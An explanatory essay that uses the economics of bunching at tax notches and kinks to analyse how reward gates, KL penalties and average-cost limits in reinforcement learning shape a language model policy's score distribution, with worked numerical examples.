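# Bunching at tax notches as a model of how AI policies respond to reward thresholds

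## What do a tax notch and a reward threshold have in common?

Bunching is the clustering of observations near a cutoff where what people gain or lose changes. Economists know it best from income tax. When a tax bill jumps once income passes a certain figure, more people than expected report incomes just below that figure, and economists use the size of this excess to estimate how strongly people respond to tax. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews the method and lists uses beyond taxation, including welfare programmes, education, regulation and private-sector prices.

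AI developers have built payoffs with the same shape as a tax notch. They often train a language model by automatically scoring its answers and rewarding the better ones, and in some training runs an answer below a set score earns nothing. If people pile up at tax cutoffs, a model's scores may also pile up at reward cutoffs, and economists' tools may be able to measure this.

### A tax bill that jumps

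Under a hypothetical income tax, anyone with an income of up to £100,000 pays 20 per cent of all of it, and anyone with more pays 25 per cent of all of it. A person on £100,000 keeps £80,000, while a person on £100,001 keeps £75,000.75. The extra pound of income costs almost £5,000, and take-home pay does not get back to £80,000 until income reaches about £106,667. Economists call the range in between the dominated region, because anyone in it would take home more if they earned £100,000 instead.

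The average tax rate is total tax divided by total income. The marginal tax rate is the share of the next pound that goes in tax. In the invented schedule, both rates are 20 per cent at an income of £90,000 and 25 per cent at £120,000. At the cutoff, the average rate jumps by five percentage points, and the pound that takes income over the cutoff is taxed at a marginal rate of about 500,000 per cent.

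A notch is a cutoff where the payoff itself jumps, as it does here, whereas at a kink only the slope of the payoff changes. Most income taxes have kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff. In a kinked version of the example, the person on £100,001 would pay £20,000.25 and still take home more than someone on £100,000. Some income taxes do have notches, though. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where each bracket's rate applied to all of a person's income. Most of the jumps there were between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points, so the jump in the invented example is large.

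Britain has both a notch and a kink at an income of £100,000. The notch is in funded childcare for working parents, which a household loses if either parent's adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Frozen childcare threshold catches more families*. The loss can be worth thousands of pounds a year. The kink is in income tax, because the tax-free personal allowance starts to shrink at £100,000. This makes the effective marginal rate 60 per cent on about the next £25,000, according to *Up to 99,000 children now miss out on childcare support* by Quilter, a financial firm. It is a kink because people still keep 40 pence of each extra pound, although Quilter calls it "another major cliff edge". The CBI (2026), a British employers' group, describes parents near the childcare limit who must either risk taking home less or cut their hours and refuse promotions.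 Parents who refuse promotions would appear in tax records as part of the bunching just under £100,000.

Taxpayers may confuse kinks with notches. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) found in South African tax records that people and small firms reacted to the lowest kink, where tax first becomes payable, much as one would expect them to react to a notch. This may be because paying any tax is a hassle, or because some of them believe the higher rate applies to their whole income.

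### A reward that jumps

In AI research, a policy is a trained system's rule for producing outputs. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the system picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the policy to make answers with higher rewards more probable.

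The numbers may come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer, or from a grader, here meaning a language model instructed to mark the work. In one experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a grader marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the mark to run from 0 to 1. Other graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reward in this case as a weighted sum of the marks on the separate criteria.

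*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes a typical way of using rewards to change a policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. A second term, the KL penalty, penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The coefficient beta, here 0.04, sets the strength of this penalty.

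A reward gate adds a cutoff to this recipe. It gives a reward, or lets other rewards count, only if a score reaches the cutoff. Suppose the reward is 1 if the grader's score reaches 0.70 and 0 otherwise, and the eight answers score 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.93. Two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. The answers at 0.71 and 0.93 are both rewarded 0.75 above that average, so they get the same push upwards. The answer at 0.69 gets the same push downwards as the one at 0.45. If the reward were the score itself, the average would be about 0.64, the answer at 0.69 would get a small push upwards, and the one at 0.93 would get a push more than four times as large as the one at 0.71.

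The figure of 0.70 is invented, but researchers do use gates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum over the rubric, but it falls to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met. An answer whose one weak essential score rises from 0.49 to 0.50 therefore goes from no reward to the full weighted sum. The gate is meant to stop high scores on other criteria from making up for a failure on an essential one. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses rubric checks to accept or reject whole groups of sampled answers, and takes the reward from a separate measure. When the researchers mixed graded rubric scores into the reward instead, results got worse on two tasks, and on one of them the model stopped revising the text it was supposed to revise.

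Rewards can have kinks as well. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on clinical reasoning, describes an optional reward that counts markers of separate reasoning steps, such as numbered points. Each of the first three markers adds a third, and further markers add nothing. The same system also has a notch, an all-or-nothing reward for correct formatting.

A reward that uses a rubric doesn't necessarily include a gate, and many designers avoid gates on purpose. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps partial credit because GRPO updates the policy using only reward differences within a group. If all eight answers in a group fail a gate, or all eight pass, their rewards are identical and provide no learning signal.

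### What bunching looks like

A histogram divides the range of a quantity into bins and counts the observations in each. The table below does this for the invented tax, with bins £2,000 wide. The middle column shows the counterfactual distribution, the one we would see without the cutoff, which is flat for simplicity.

| Income | Taxpayers without the notch | Taxpayers with the notch |
|---|---|---|
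| £96,001 to £98,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| £98,001 to £100,000 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| £100,001 to £102,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| £102,001 to £104,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| £104,001 to £106,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| £106,001 to £108,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| £108,001 to £110,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| £110,001 to £112,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The bin that ends at the cutoff holds 2,400 more people than it would without the notch, and this surplus is called the excess mass. The five bins above the cutoff are short by 800, 700, 500, 300 and 100 people, and this total shortfall of 2,400 is called the missing mass. The two totals match because everyone in this example who left the bins above the cutoff moved to just below it. Researchers can't observe the middle column in real data, and most of the work in bunching studies goes into estimating it.

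A density is the same picture drawn as a curve. Its height is the share of observations per unit of the quantity, so the area under any part of the curve is the share of observations in that range. If the country had 100,000 taxpayers, a £2,000-wide bin with 1,000 of them would hold 1 per cent, and the density there would be 0.0005 per cent per pound. Unlike a count, the height doesn't depend on the width of the bins.

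Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, describe the signature of a tax notch as excess mass on the low-tax side together with missing mass on the high-tax side. In practice, Anagol and colleagues note, bunching at a kink usually looks like a tent, with a sharp peak and similar slopes on either side, while bunching at a notch is lopsided, with a spread-out surplus below and a thinned but not empty region above. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, adds that where the counterfactual density is already falling steeply, the observed density above the notch can also fall throughout, with no dip, so the missing mass is visible only in comparison with an estimate of the counterfactual.

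For a reward gate, the histogram would contain scores recorded before the gate turns them into pass or fail. The pass rate is no substitute. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* reports that its gates rejected fewer groups as training went on, at least on two of its tasks, but this doesn't show whether the answers passed comfortably or barely. Threshold hugging, the AI counterpart of bunching, means that more scores fall just past the cutoff than a higher pass rate alone would produce. Some graders make this harder to detect. One that gives only whole marks from 1 to 10 will produce spikes at those ten values whatever the incentives are, a pattern known as heaping.

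### When the pile is a nuisance

Other researchers use cutoffs to find out what a treatment does. In a regression-discontinuity design, they compare units just on either side of the cutoff. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, work through a study of Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections. Municipalities that elected a mayor from an Islamic party later had, on average, a smaller share of young women finishing high school, but those places may have been more conservative to begin with. Municipalities where the party barely won or barely lost should be alike in most other respects, and among these, a larger share of young women finished high school where the party had won.

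The comparison fails if units can choose their side. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship for students above a certain exam mark, where parents can appeal against the mark. If the parents who win appeals also help most with homework, students just above the line will do better later on with or without the scholarship. The problem comes from precise control over the mark. Studying harder does not cause it by itself, because luck still decides who lands one mark above the line and who lands one mark below. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares precise control to a drug trial in which patients learn that only those in waiting room A will get the drug. Room A fills up, and the crowding reveals that patients chose their room. His test, in effect, checks for crowding on one side of a cutoff.

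Crowding at a threshold is a problem for someone evaluating a scholarship, but it is the data for someone studying how people respond to a tax. McCrary mentions earlier work by the economist Emmanuel Saez that measured tax avoidance from a break in the density of reported incomes. Jales and Yu (2017), in *Identification and Estimation Using a Density Discontinuity Approach*, likewise observe that the sorting around a threshold is often what the researcher wants to study. Anyone looking for threshold hugging in a trained model is also studying the crowding itself, as the tax economist does.

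### From taxpayer to policy

The comparison between the two settings pairs their parts as follows.

| Income tax | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Policy |
| Income | Score |
| Tax schedule | Reward function |
| Notch at £100,000 | Reward gate at 0.70 |
| Cost of effort | Whatever makes a higher score costly, such as the KL penalty |
| Favoured side: at or below the cutoff | Favoured side: at or above the cutoff |

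The row on costs is the least obvious. People earn less than they could because work takes time and effort. For a policy, the equivalent constraint is the KL penalty, which increases as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If answers scoring 0.95 were very rare under the reference policy, making them common would take a large change in the output probabilities and so incur a large penalty. The first row is also a looser fit than it looks. A tax histogram contains one income from each of many people, whereas a score histogram may contain thousands of answers from a single policy.

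The two cases differ in the last row, because incomes bunch just below a tax notch and scores bunch at or just above a pass mark. The table of incomes would have to be read from the bottom up to resemble a set of gated scores, which has a surplus at 0.70 and just over and a shortfall at 0.69 and under.

The reversal also changes what it takes to cross the cutoff. A taxpayer just above the notch can cross it by working less, gaining both money and free time. An answer just below the gate has to score higher, which is normally harder. Kleven and Waseem note the same asymmetry within taxation: even people whose earnings do not respond to marginal rates would earn less to escape a jump in their tax bill, but they would not earn more to reach a drop in it. A pass mark therefore has no equivalent of the dominated region, and scores of 0.69 are not in themselves a sign that the policy has failed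 to respond to the gate.

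## Where does a taxpayer end up when the tax bill jumps?

A cluster of incomes just under a tax notch shows that some people responded to it. Economists use a simple model of how people choose their incomes to estimate how strongly they responded and how far above the cutoff their incomes would otherwise have been. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied the model to kinks in the US income tax, and Kleven and Waseem later extended it to notches.

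### Choosing an income

People in the model like money after tax, dislike the effort of earning it, and differ only in ability. Write z for income before tax, c for take-home pay and n for ability. Each person picks the income that makes this as large as possible:

c − n/(1 + 1/e) × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

The part after the minus sign is the cost of effort, measured in pounds. The elasticity, e, is the percentage change in income when the share of each pound kept after tax changes by one per cent. In the basic model, everyone has the same e.

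A taxpayer with an ability of £100,000 and an elasticity of 0.25 has an effort cost of £20,000 × (z/100,000)^5, where z is their income. Earning the first £50,000 takes £625 worth of effort, and earning the next £50,000 takes £19,375 worth. At £100,000, earning one more pound takes a pound's worth of effort, so with no tax they would stop there. In the model, a person's ability is the income they would choose if there were no tax.

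Under a flat tax at rate t, an extra pound of income adds only 1 − t to take-home pay. People stop earning when the effort of the next pound costs that much, which happens at

z = n(1 − t)^e

At a tax rate of 10 per cent, the person in the example earns about £97,400. If abilities vary smoothly across the population, incomes under a flat tax do too. This income distribution is called the counterfactual distribution. Below, "former income" means what a person would earn under the flat tax.

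The model leaves out income effects, so nobody in it works less because they have become richer. A tax therefore changes what people earn only by changing what they gain from earning more or less.

### At a kink

Suppose a flat 10 per cent income tax rises to 12.5 per cent on income above £100,000. People who earned less than £100,000 before the change still earn the same amount. Someone who earned £110,000 now keeps 87.5 pence of the last pound instead of 90 pence. With an elasticity of 0.25, they cut their income by about 0.7 per cent, to roughly £109,230.

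A person who used to earn £100,300 would also like to cut their income by 0.7 per cent. But that would take them below £100,000, where they still keep 90 pence of each extra pound and would rather earn more. So they end up at exactly £100,000.

The marginal buncher is the person with the highest former income who still ends up at the cutoff. Here, that person earned £100,707, and a cut of 0.7 per cent brings their income down to £100,000. Everyone who earned between £100,000 and £100,707 bunches at the cutoff, and everyone who earned more also reduces their income by 0.7 per cent. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, writes this rule in logarithms, where the whole upper part of the distribution shifts down by a fixed distance. The shift fills the space that the bunchers left, so a kink produces a spike at the cutoff but no hole above it.

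Write K for the cutoff, D for the distance from the cutoff up to the marginal buncher's former income, and t₀ and t₁ for the lower and higher tax rates. For a small kink, Saez shows that

D/K ≈ e × (t₁ − t₀)/(1 − t₀)

This is the definition of the elasticity applied to the marginal buncher. The left side is the percentage cut in their income, and the fraction on the right is the percentage fall in the share they keep. Saez points out that a rise in the tax rate from 0 to 10 per cent should therefore have the same effect as a rise from 90 to 91 per cent, because both reduce the share kept by a tenth.

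The excess mass B is the number of people with former incomes in the stretch of length D. If h is the number of taxpayers per pound of income that there would be near the cutoff without the kink, then

B ≈ h × D

The two formulas together turn a count of people into an elasticity. Suppose that without bunching there would be one taxpayer for every £2 of income, as in the previous section's table. About 353 people then bunch. An economist would divide this surplus by 0.5 taxpayers per pound to get a D of about £707, or 0.7 per cent of the cutoff. The share kept fell by 2.8 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.7 divided by 2.8, or 0.25.

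For larger kinks the approximation gets worse, and Saez gives an exact version for this utility function:

1 + D/K = ((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁))^e

The weak point is h, which economists usually have to estimate from incomes further from the cutoff. Huang proves that two different elasticities, each paired with a suitable counterfactual density, can produce the same observed distribution, so the spike alone can't determine the elasticity.

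### At a notch

Suppose now that the 12.5 per cent rate applies to all of a person's income once it passes £100,000. This jump is half as large as the one in the earlier example, and about as large as the bigger ones in Pakistan. Someone earning £100,000 keeps £90,000, while someone earning a pound more keeps about £87,501. Take-home pay returns to £90,000 at an income of about £102,857 (£90,000 divided by 0.875).

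The dominated region is the range of incomes just above the cutoff where people take home less than they would at the cutoff. No one should have an income in this range, whatever their exact preferences, as long as they like money and dislike effort. Mavrokonstantis (2022), in *Optimization Theory Behind the bunching Package*, notes that the region's upper end depends only on the cutoff and the two tax rates, so an economist can locate it before estimating anything.

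The dominated region should be empty even if the elasticity e is close to zero. In that case, earning any amount up to one's ability n takes almost no effort, and earning more takes a prohibitive amount. Someone with an ability of £102,000 would earn £102,000 under any flat tax. With the notch, they would take home £89,250 at that income and £90,000 at the cutoff, so they move down to the cutoff. Someone with an ability of £103,000 takes home £90,125 and stays where they are. Kleven and Waseem show that with an elasticity of zero, the people who bunch are exactly those whose incomes were in the dominated region before the notch. At a kink, nobody bunches if the elasticity is zero.

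With a positive elasticity, people also come from above the dominated region, because earning less saves them effort that they value. The marginal buncher is now someone who is indifferent between two incomes: the cutoff, and the best income they could choose above it. Write r for K/(K + D), the cutoff as a fraction of the marginal buncher's former income. Kleven and Waseem's condition, slightly rearranged, is

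r − r^(1 + 1/e)/(1 + 1/e) = ((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀))^(1 + e)/(1 + e)

The left side is the value of bunching, which is take-home pay at the cutoff minus the cost of the effort needed to earn it. The right side is the value of staying above the cutoff, with the effort cost already subtracted from take-home pay. All the terms are fractions of the marginal buncher's former take-home pay, so ability doesn't appear in the equation.

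No formula gives the answer directly, but a computer can find it by trial and error. With an elasticity of 0.25, r is about 0.8748, and the marginal buncher's former income is about £114,317. If they stay above the cutoff, the higher tax rate leads them to trim this to £113,515. Their two options are equally good:

| | Earn £100,000 | Earn £113,515 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | £90,000 | £99,325 |
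| Cost of effort | £10,540 | £19,865 |
| Pay minus effort | £79,460 | £79,460 |

Nobody chooses an income between £100,000 and £113,515, which is why the distribution has a hole there. People less able than the marginal buncher prefer £100,000 to anything above it, while more able people stay in the upper bracket and earn more than £113,515. The dominated region is only the first £2,857 of this hole. In the rest of it, a person would take home more than £90,000, but the extra money wouldn't be worth the extra work.

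The next table solves the model for other elasticities, with the kink from the previous example for comparison.

| Elasticity | Marginal buncher's former income, kink | Marginal buncher's former income, notch | Upper end of the hole, notch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bunching | £102,857 | £102,857 |
| 0.1 | £100,282 | £109,174 | £108,867 |
| 0.25 | £100,707 | £114,317 | £113,515 |
| 0.5 | £101,419 | £120,632 | £118,945 |

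At an elasticity of 0.25, the notch draws people from a range of incomes about 20 times as wide as the kink does. With one taxpayer for every £2 of income, about 7,160 people bunch at the notch, compared with 353 at the kink. Even an elasticity of 0.1 brings people down from more than £9,000 above the cutoff. A large pile at a notch is therefore compatible with a small elasticity, and Kleven and Waseem report both for Pakistan. Multiplying h by D assumes that the counterfactual density is flat from the cutoff to the marginal buncher, which is a stronger assumption over the notch's £14,317 than over the kink's £707.

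The indifference condition also relies on a particular utility function, which nobody can verify. Kleven and Waseem offer a shortcut that avoids this assumption by treating the notch as a large kink. In the example, the marginal buncher's tax bill would rise by £4,290 between £100,000 and £114,317, an implicit marginal rate of about 30 per cent. A kink from 10 to 30 per cent would need an elasticity of about 0.65 to move someone that far, but the true figure is 0.25. Because the shortcut overstates the elasticity, Kleven and Waseem present it as an upper bound. Mavrokonstantis gives a refined version that produces a closer estimate of 0.34.

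### When people differ in how they respond

If elasticities vary from person to person, the hole partly fills in. The dominated region stays empty, but people with low elasticities remain at incomes just above it. In Kleven and Waseem's account, the density rises gradually until it meets the counterfactual at the point where the most responsive people stop bunching. The size of the pile now reflects the average D. Putting that average into the notch condition gives only a rough figure for the average elasticity, because D isn't proportional to e.

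Kinks have a similar problem. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, point out that Saez's method uses the number of bunchers to estimate the marginal buncher's former income. That works if everyone has the same elasticity. If elasticities vary, some people with fairly high former incomes bunch while others with lower ones don't, so the count no longer identifies any particular person. Dutz and colleagues tested the standard assumptions on tax records of self-employed Norwegians. They rejected the model with a single elasticity and no income effects, but did not reject a model with varying elasticities and no income effects.

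### Frictions

In real tax records, some people have incomes in the dominated region. Economists use the term optimisation frictions for whatever keeps people from the income they would otherwise choose. Some people don't know about the cutoff or misunderstand it, and others find it hard to change what they earn. In the model from *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2009), firms offer jobs with fixed hours, and a worker who wants different hours has to search for another job.

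A third friction is that people can't hit an income target exactly. Saez mentions year-end bonuses, and fund dividends that arrive after people have decided how much to work. When he adds random shocks like these to the model, the spike at a kink spreads into a hump. The hump is wider than the shocks alone would make it, because people who can't be sure which side of the kink they will land on respond as if the tax rate rose gradually. This spreads out their targets, and the shocks then scatter their actual incomes around those targets. In Saez's simulations, the variance of the hump is about twice the variance of the shocks.

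Small frictions can stop people from responding to a kink because so little is at stake. In the example, the marginal buncher at the kink who ignores it and stays on £100,707 loses the equivalent of about £9. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (2012) examined the tax changes that economists had used to measure how much employed people adjust their work, and found that ignoring those changes would typically have cost people less than 1 per cent of their earnings. At the notch, someone who stays on a former income of £101,000 loses about £2,500, made up of £1,625 in take-home pay and about £880 worth of unnecessary effort, so many more people should find it worthwhile to adjust their income.

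Someone can end up in the dominated region without having made a mistake. Anagol and colleagues model people who choose from a limited set of incomes scattered around the one they want. If the person in the last example can choose only between jobs paying £85,000 and £101,000, they are better off with the second, even though they would prefer a job paying £100,000.

Economists can use the people in the dominated region to estimate what share of taxpayers frictions hold back, because without frictions nobody would be there. Suppose 1,429 taxpayers would have incomes in the region without the notch, and 857 of them (60 per cent) are still there with it. If frictions hold back the same share of everyone who would otherwise bunch, about 2,860 people bunch at the notch instead of 7,160.

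An economist who did not correct this pile for frictions would estimate D at about £5,730 and the elasticity at about 0.03. Kleven and Waseem divide the pile by the share of people who are free to respond, here 0.4, which recovers the original 7,160 people and the elasticity of 0.25. They interpret the corrected figure as the long-run response, after people have had time to overcome the frictions. In this example, the uncorrected pile is 40 per cent of its proper size, but it implies an elasticity only about an eighth of the true one.

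The correction is probably too small. The gain from moving to the cutoff is about £2,500 for people just above it and shrinks to almost nothing for the marginal buncher, so a given adjustment cost will hold back more people at higher incomes than in the dominated region. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the corrected elasticity as a lower bound. It would be exact only if some people faced no adjustment cost and the rest faced one too large to overcome. For an upper bound, they take the income at which the observed distribution rejoins the counterfactual as the marginal buncher's former income. This method attributes everyone left in the hole to frictions, including people who stay because their elasticity is low. They consider it less reliable because it depends on estimating the counterfactual over a wide range of incomes.

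This kind of correction isn't possible at kinks, because they have no dominated region. A small pile at a kink could mean that people hardly care about the tax rate, or that they care a lot but can't easily adjust. These two cases imply very different long-run outcomes.

Alosa (2025), in *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, notes that an official threshold can become a reference point, which people aim for because it is prominent. This makes the pile larger than the tax alone would, so the elasticity calculated from it is too high. A large notch may also lead some people to stop working, which adds to the missing mass above the cutoff without adding to the pile below it. Kleven and Waseem expect this effect to be negligible just above the cutoff, where people can keep nearly everything they had by earning slightly less.

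## What should a trained policy's scores look like at a reward gate?

A taxpayer in the previous section's model picks one income, whereas training changes the probabilities of all of a policy's possible answers together. We can derive how a reward gate then changes the histogram of scores if training finds the best possible policy, though real training may fall short of that.

### Reweighting the reference policy

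Write π₀(y) for the probability of an answer y under the reference policy, π(y) for its probability under the trained policy, and r(y) for its reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to make this as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's answers, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

If shifting a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total, the policy isn't yet the best one. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

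π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of this kind. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it for decision problems by 2007, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

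Now suppose a gate pays a bonus D for any score s at or above a cutoff c, and nothing otherwise. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(D/β)/Z and that of every failing answer by 1/Z. If f₀(s) is the density of scores under the reference policy, the density after training is

f(s) = f₀(s)/Z below the cutoff

f(s) = f₀(s) × exp(D/β)/Z at or above it

If f₀ is continuous at c, the heights just below and just above the cutoff differ by a factor of exp(D/β), so the natural logarithm of the density jumps by D/β there.

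The pass rate follows from the same formula. If a share P₀ of the reference policy's answers pass, the share that pass after training is

P = P₀ exp(D/β)/(1 − P₀ + P₀ exp(D/β))

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives this for any pass/fail reward. If the reference policy passes 30 per cent of the time and the bonus is worth twice β, the trained policy's score density just above the gate is e² (about 7.4) times the density just below it, and the pass rate rises to 76 per cent.

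Pooling scores across prompts doesn't change the size of the jump. Prompts have different pass rates and so different values of Z, but within each prompt the density just above the cutoff is still exp(D/β) times the density just below. Adding another reward that varies smoothly with the score doesn't change the ratio either, because it multiplies the density on both sides of the cutoff by the same amount. If the gate lets other rewards count instead of adding a fixed bonus, D is the size of those other rewards. If they differ between answers, the density ratio is the average of exp(D/β) over the reference policy's answers at the cutoff.

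Random noise in the grader removes the jump at the cutoff. If the same answer might score 0.69 on one marking and 0.71 on the next, training can only favour answers that are likely to pass. When those answers are graded again, their scores will spread smoothly across the cutoff. Similarly, Saez's taxpayers can't control their income exactly when an unexpected bonus arrives at the end of the year.

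### Pushing over the gate, or hugging it

A pure gate raises the pass rate without making scores cluster near the cutoff. In the example, an answer that scores 0.71 and one that scores 0.99 both become about 2.5 times as likely, so their relative frequency stays the same. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is what we would get by sampling from the reference policy and throwing away every answer that fails.

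The shortfall below the gate is also spread across a wide range of scores. Answers scoring 0.10 and those scoring 0.69 both become about a third as common as they were. A tax notch, by contrast, draws people from a limited range of incomes and leaves a hole next to the cutoff.

Scores hug the cutoff only if something penalises higher scores. Suppose longer answers score better, but another part of the reward favours brevity, so that each extra 0.01 of score lowers the reward by 0.1β, or 10β over the full scale from 0 to 1. The optimal score density then has an extra factor of exp(−10s), where s is the score. If the reference density is uniform and the cutoff is 0.70, the density at 0.70 is e³, or about 20, times the density at 1.0.

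Reaching 0.70 now incurs a penalty of 7β, so a bonus of 2β no longer has much effect, and the pass rate drops to 0.6 per cent. A bonus of 10β raises it to 95 per cent. The table compares the two cases, both starting from the same uniform reference policy.

| Score | Reference policy | Gate only, bonus of 2β | Gate and cost, bonus of 10β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | 60% | 20.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 10% | 3.4% | Less than 0.1% |
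| 0.70 to 0.80 | 10% | 25.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 10% | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 10% | 25.3% | 8.6% |

With the gate alone, a third of passing answers score below 0.80, the same as under the reference policy. Adding the cost raises this to two thirds. The last column also looks more like a tax notch, because density is lowest just below the cutoff. An answer there incurs nearly the full cost of passing and gets no bonus, so most of the remaining failures score close to zero.

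The bonus sets the height of the jump at the gate, which is still D/β, and the cost sets how fast the density falls above the gate. When the reward depends only on the score, β × ln(f(s)/f₀(s)) equals the reward at each score, up to a constant. A plot of this quantity against the score would be flat on both sides of a pure gate and slope downwards where the cost rises with the score.

This is why a pile of scores just past the gate isn't enough to show hugging. If the reference policy rarely passes, and usually only barely when it does, the trained policy's passing scores will crowd the cutoff too. The KL penalty doesn't add to this crowding. It discourages the trained policy from making rare answers common, but it favors keeping passing answers as common relative to each other as they were in the reference policy. The first section listed the penalty as the counterpart of a taxpayer's effort,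 but at a pure gate it doesn't discourage scores well past the cutoff the way effort discourages earning more.

Pooling prompts can also make scores appear to hug the cutoff. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90 per cent pass rate under the reference policy, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent pass rate. At a bonus of 2β, the hard prompts' share of all passing answers rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If answers to hard prompts tend to pass narrowly, the pooled scores will shift towards the cutoff, even though the shape of the score distribution above it hasn't changed for any single prompt.

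Deployed systems may have softer gates than this. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward behind AI search on the platform RedNote. The reward multiplies a weighted average of quality scores by a factor that falls when an answer does badly on "bottom-line" criteria such as factual grounding. The factor is a geometric mean, with a small constant added so that a single zero doesn't make the whole reward zero. With three such criteria, two of them perfect, and a constant of 0.01, the factor is about 0.21 if the third score is 0, 0.80 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. The factor rises steeply near zero but has no cutoff, so the ideal score density has no jump. The reward also has terms for richness and conciseness, and raising the score on one could lower the score on the other.

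### Limits on the average

Some rules limit a policy's average instead of each output. A common goal in safe reinforcement learning is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the policy's expected total cost within a limit (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026, *CSPO*). The cost might be collisions for a robot or words for a language model.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every optimal policy under a limit on average cost has an average cost exactly equal to that limit. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where some policy satisfies the limit but no policy that would be optimal without the limit does.

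The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose answers may average at most 500 words. One policy averages 400 words and earns a reward of 0.60, while the best policy without the limit averages 900 words and earns 0.80. Using the 900-word policy for one answer in five and the 400-word policy for the rest gives an average of exactly 500 words and a reward of 0.64, so the 400-word policy isn't the best one within the limit. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of the allowance unused. It also applies to an objective with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture is never larger than the weighted average of the two policies' penalties.

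None of this makes individual answers bunch at 500 words. Half could have 100 words and half 900. To see what the distribution would look like, write C(y) for the cost of an answer and d for the limit. The usual method subtracts λ × (average cost − d) from the objective, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − λC(y))/β)/Z

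The limit d drops out of the formula because λd is the same for every answer. The penalty makes answers gradually rarer as their cost rises. If the reference density of costs is smooth and the other rewards don't jump at d, the trained density doesn't jump there either.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training with a fixed penalty weight is equivalent to fixing this multiplier. Their alternative updates the multiplier during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. That can bring the average to d, but the penalty on each answer still has no jump at d. A density test there would therefore find no bunching, even if the policy's average were exactly at the limit.

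In practice, a trained policy may not land on the limit even on average. Fan and colleagues caution that their theorem applies to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy as good as the constrained optimum. In their test on a simulated navigation task, two existing methods settled well inside the limit, while a method designed to reach the boundary stayed close to it and earned more reward. Belouadah and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the multiplier adjusts late and the policy swings back and forth across the limit.

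A pile at the limit would appear in a different histogram, one in which each policy corresponds to a taxpayer. If a developer trained many policies on different tasks with the same limit on average cost, and plotted each policy's average cost, all the policies constrained by the limit should fall exactly at it.

### Where the tax model stops fitting

The scores from one policy are repeated draws from a single probability distribution, whereas tax data record the choices of many people. Training changes how often the policy gives each answer but doesn't move any individual answer from 0.69 to 0.70, so there is no marginal buncher whose former score an economist could look for.

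Economists have to estimate the elasticity, but developers set D and β themselves, so they can calculate the ideal jump before training starts. If the measured jump is a different size, developers learn something about the training process or the grader, because they already knew the incentive.

A language model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, from an alphabet of three, that pass if the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the filtered model spreads its probability over all nine. The policy chooses its last symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't reliably match the first. When β was 0.1, training put 97 per cent of the probability on a single sequence, the same symbol three times. A language model that collapsed onto a few answers like this would have spikes in its score histogram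 at those answers' scores, whether or not they were near the gate.

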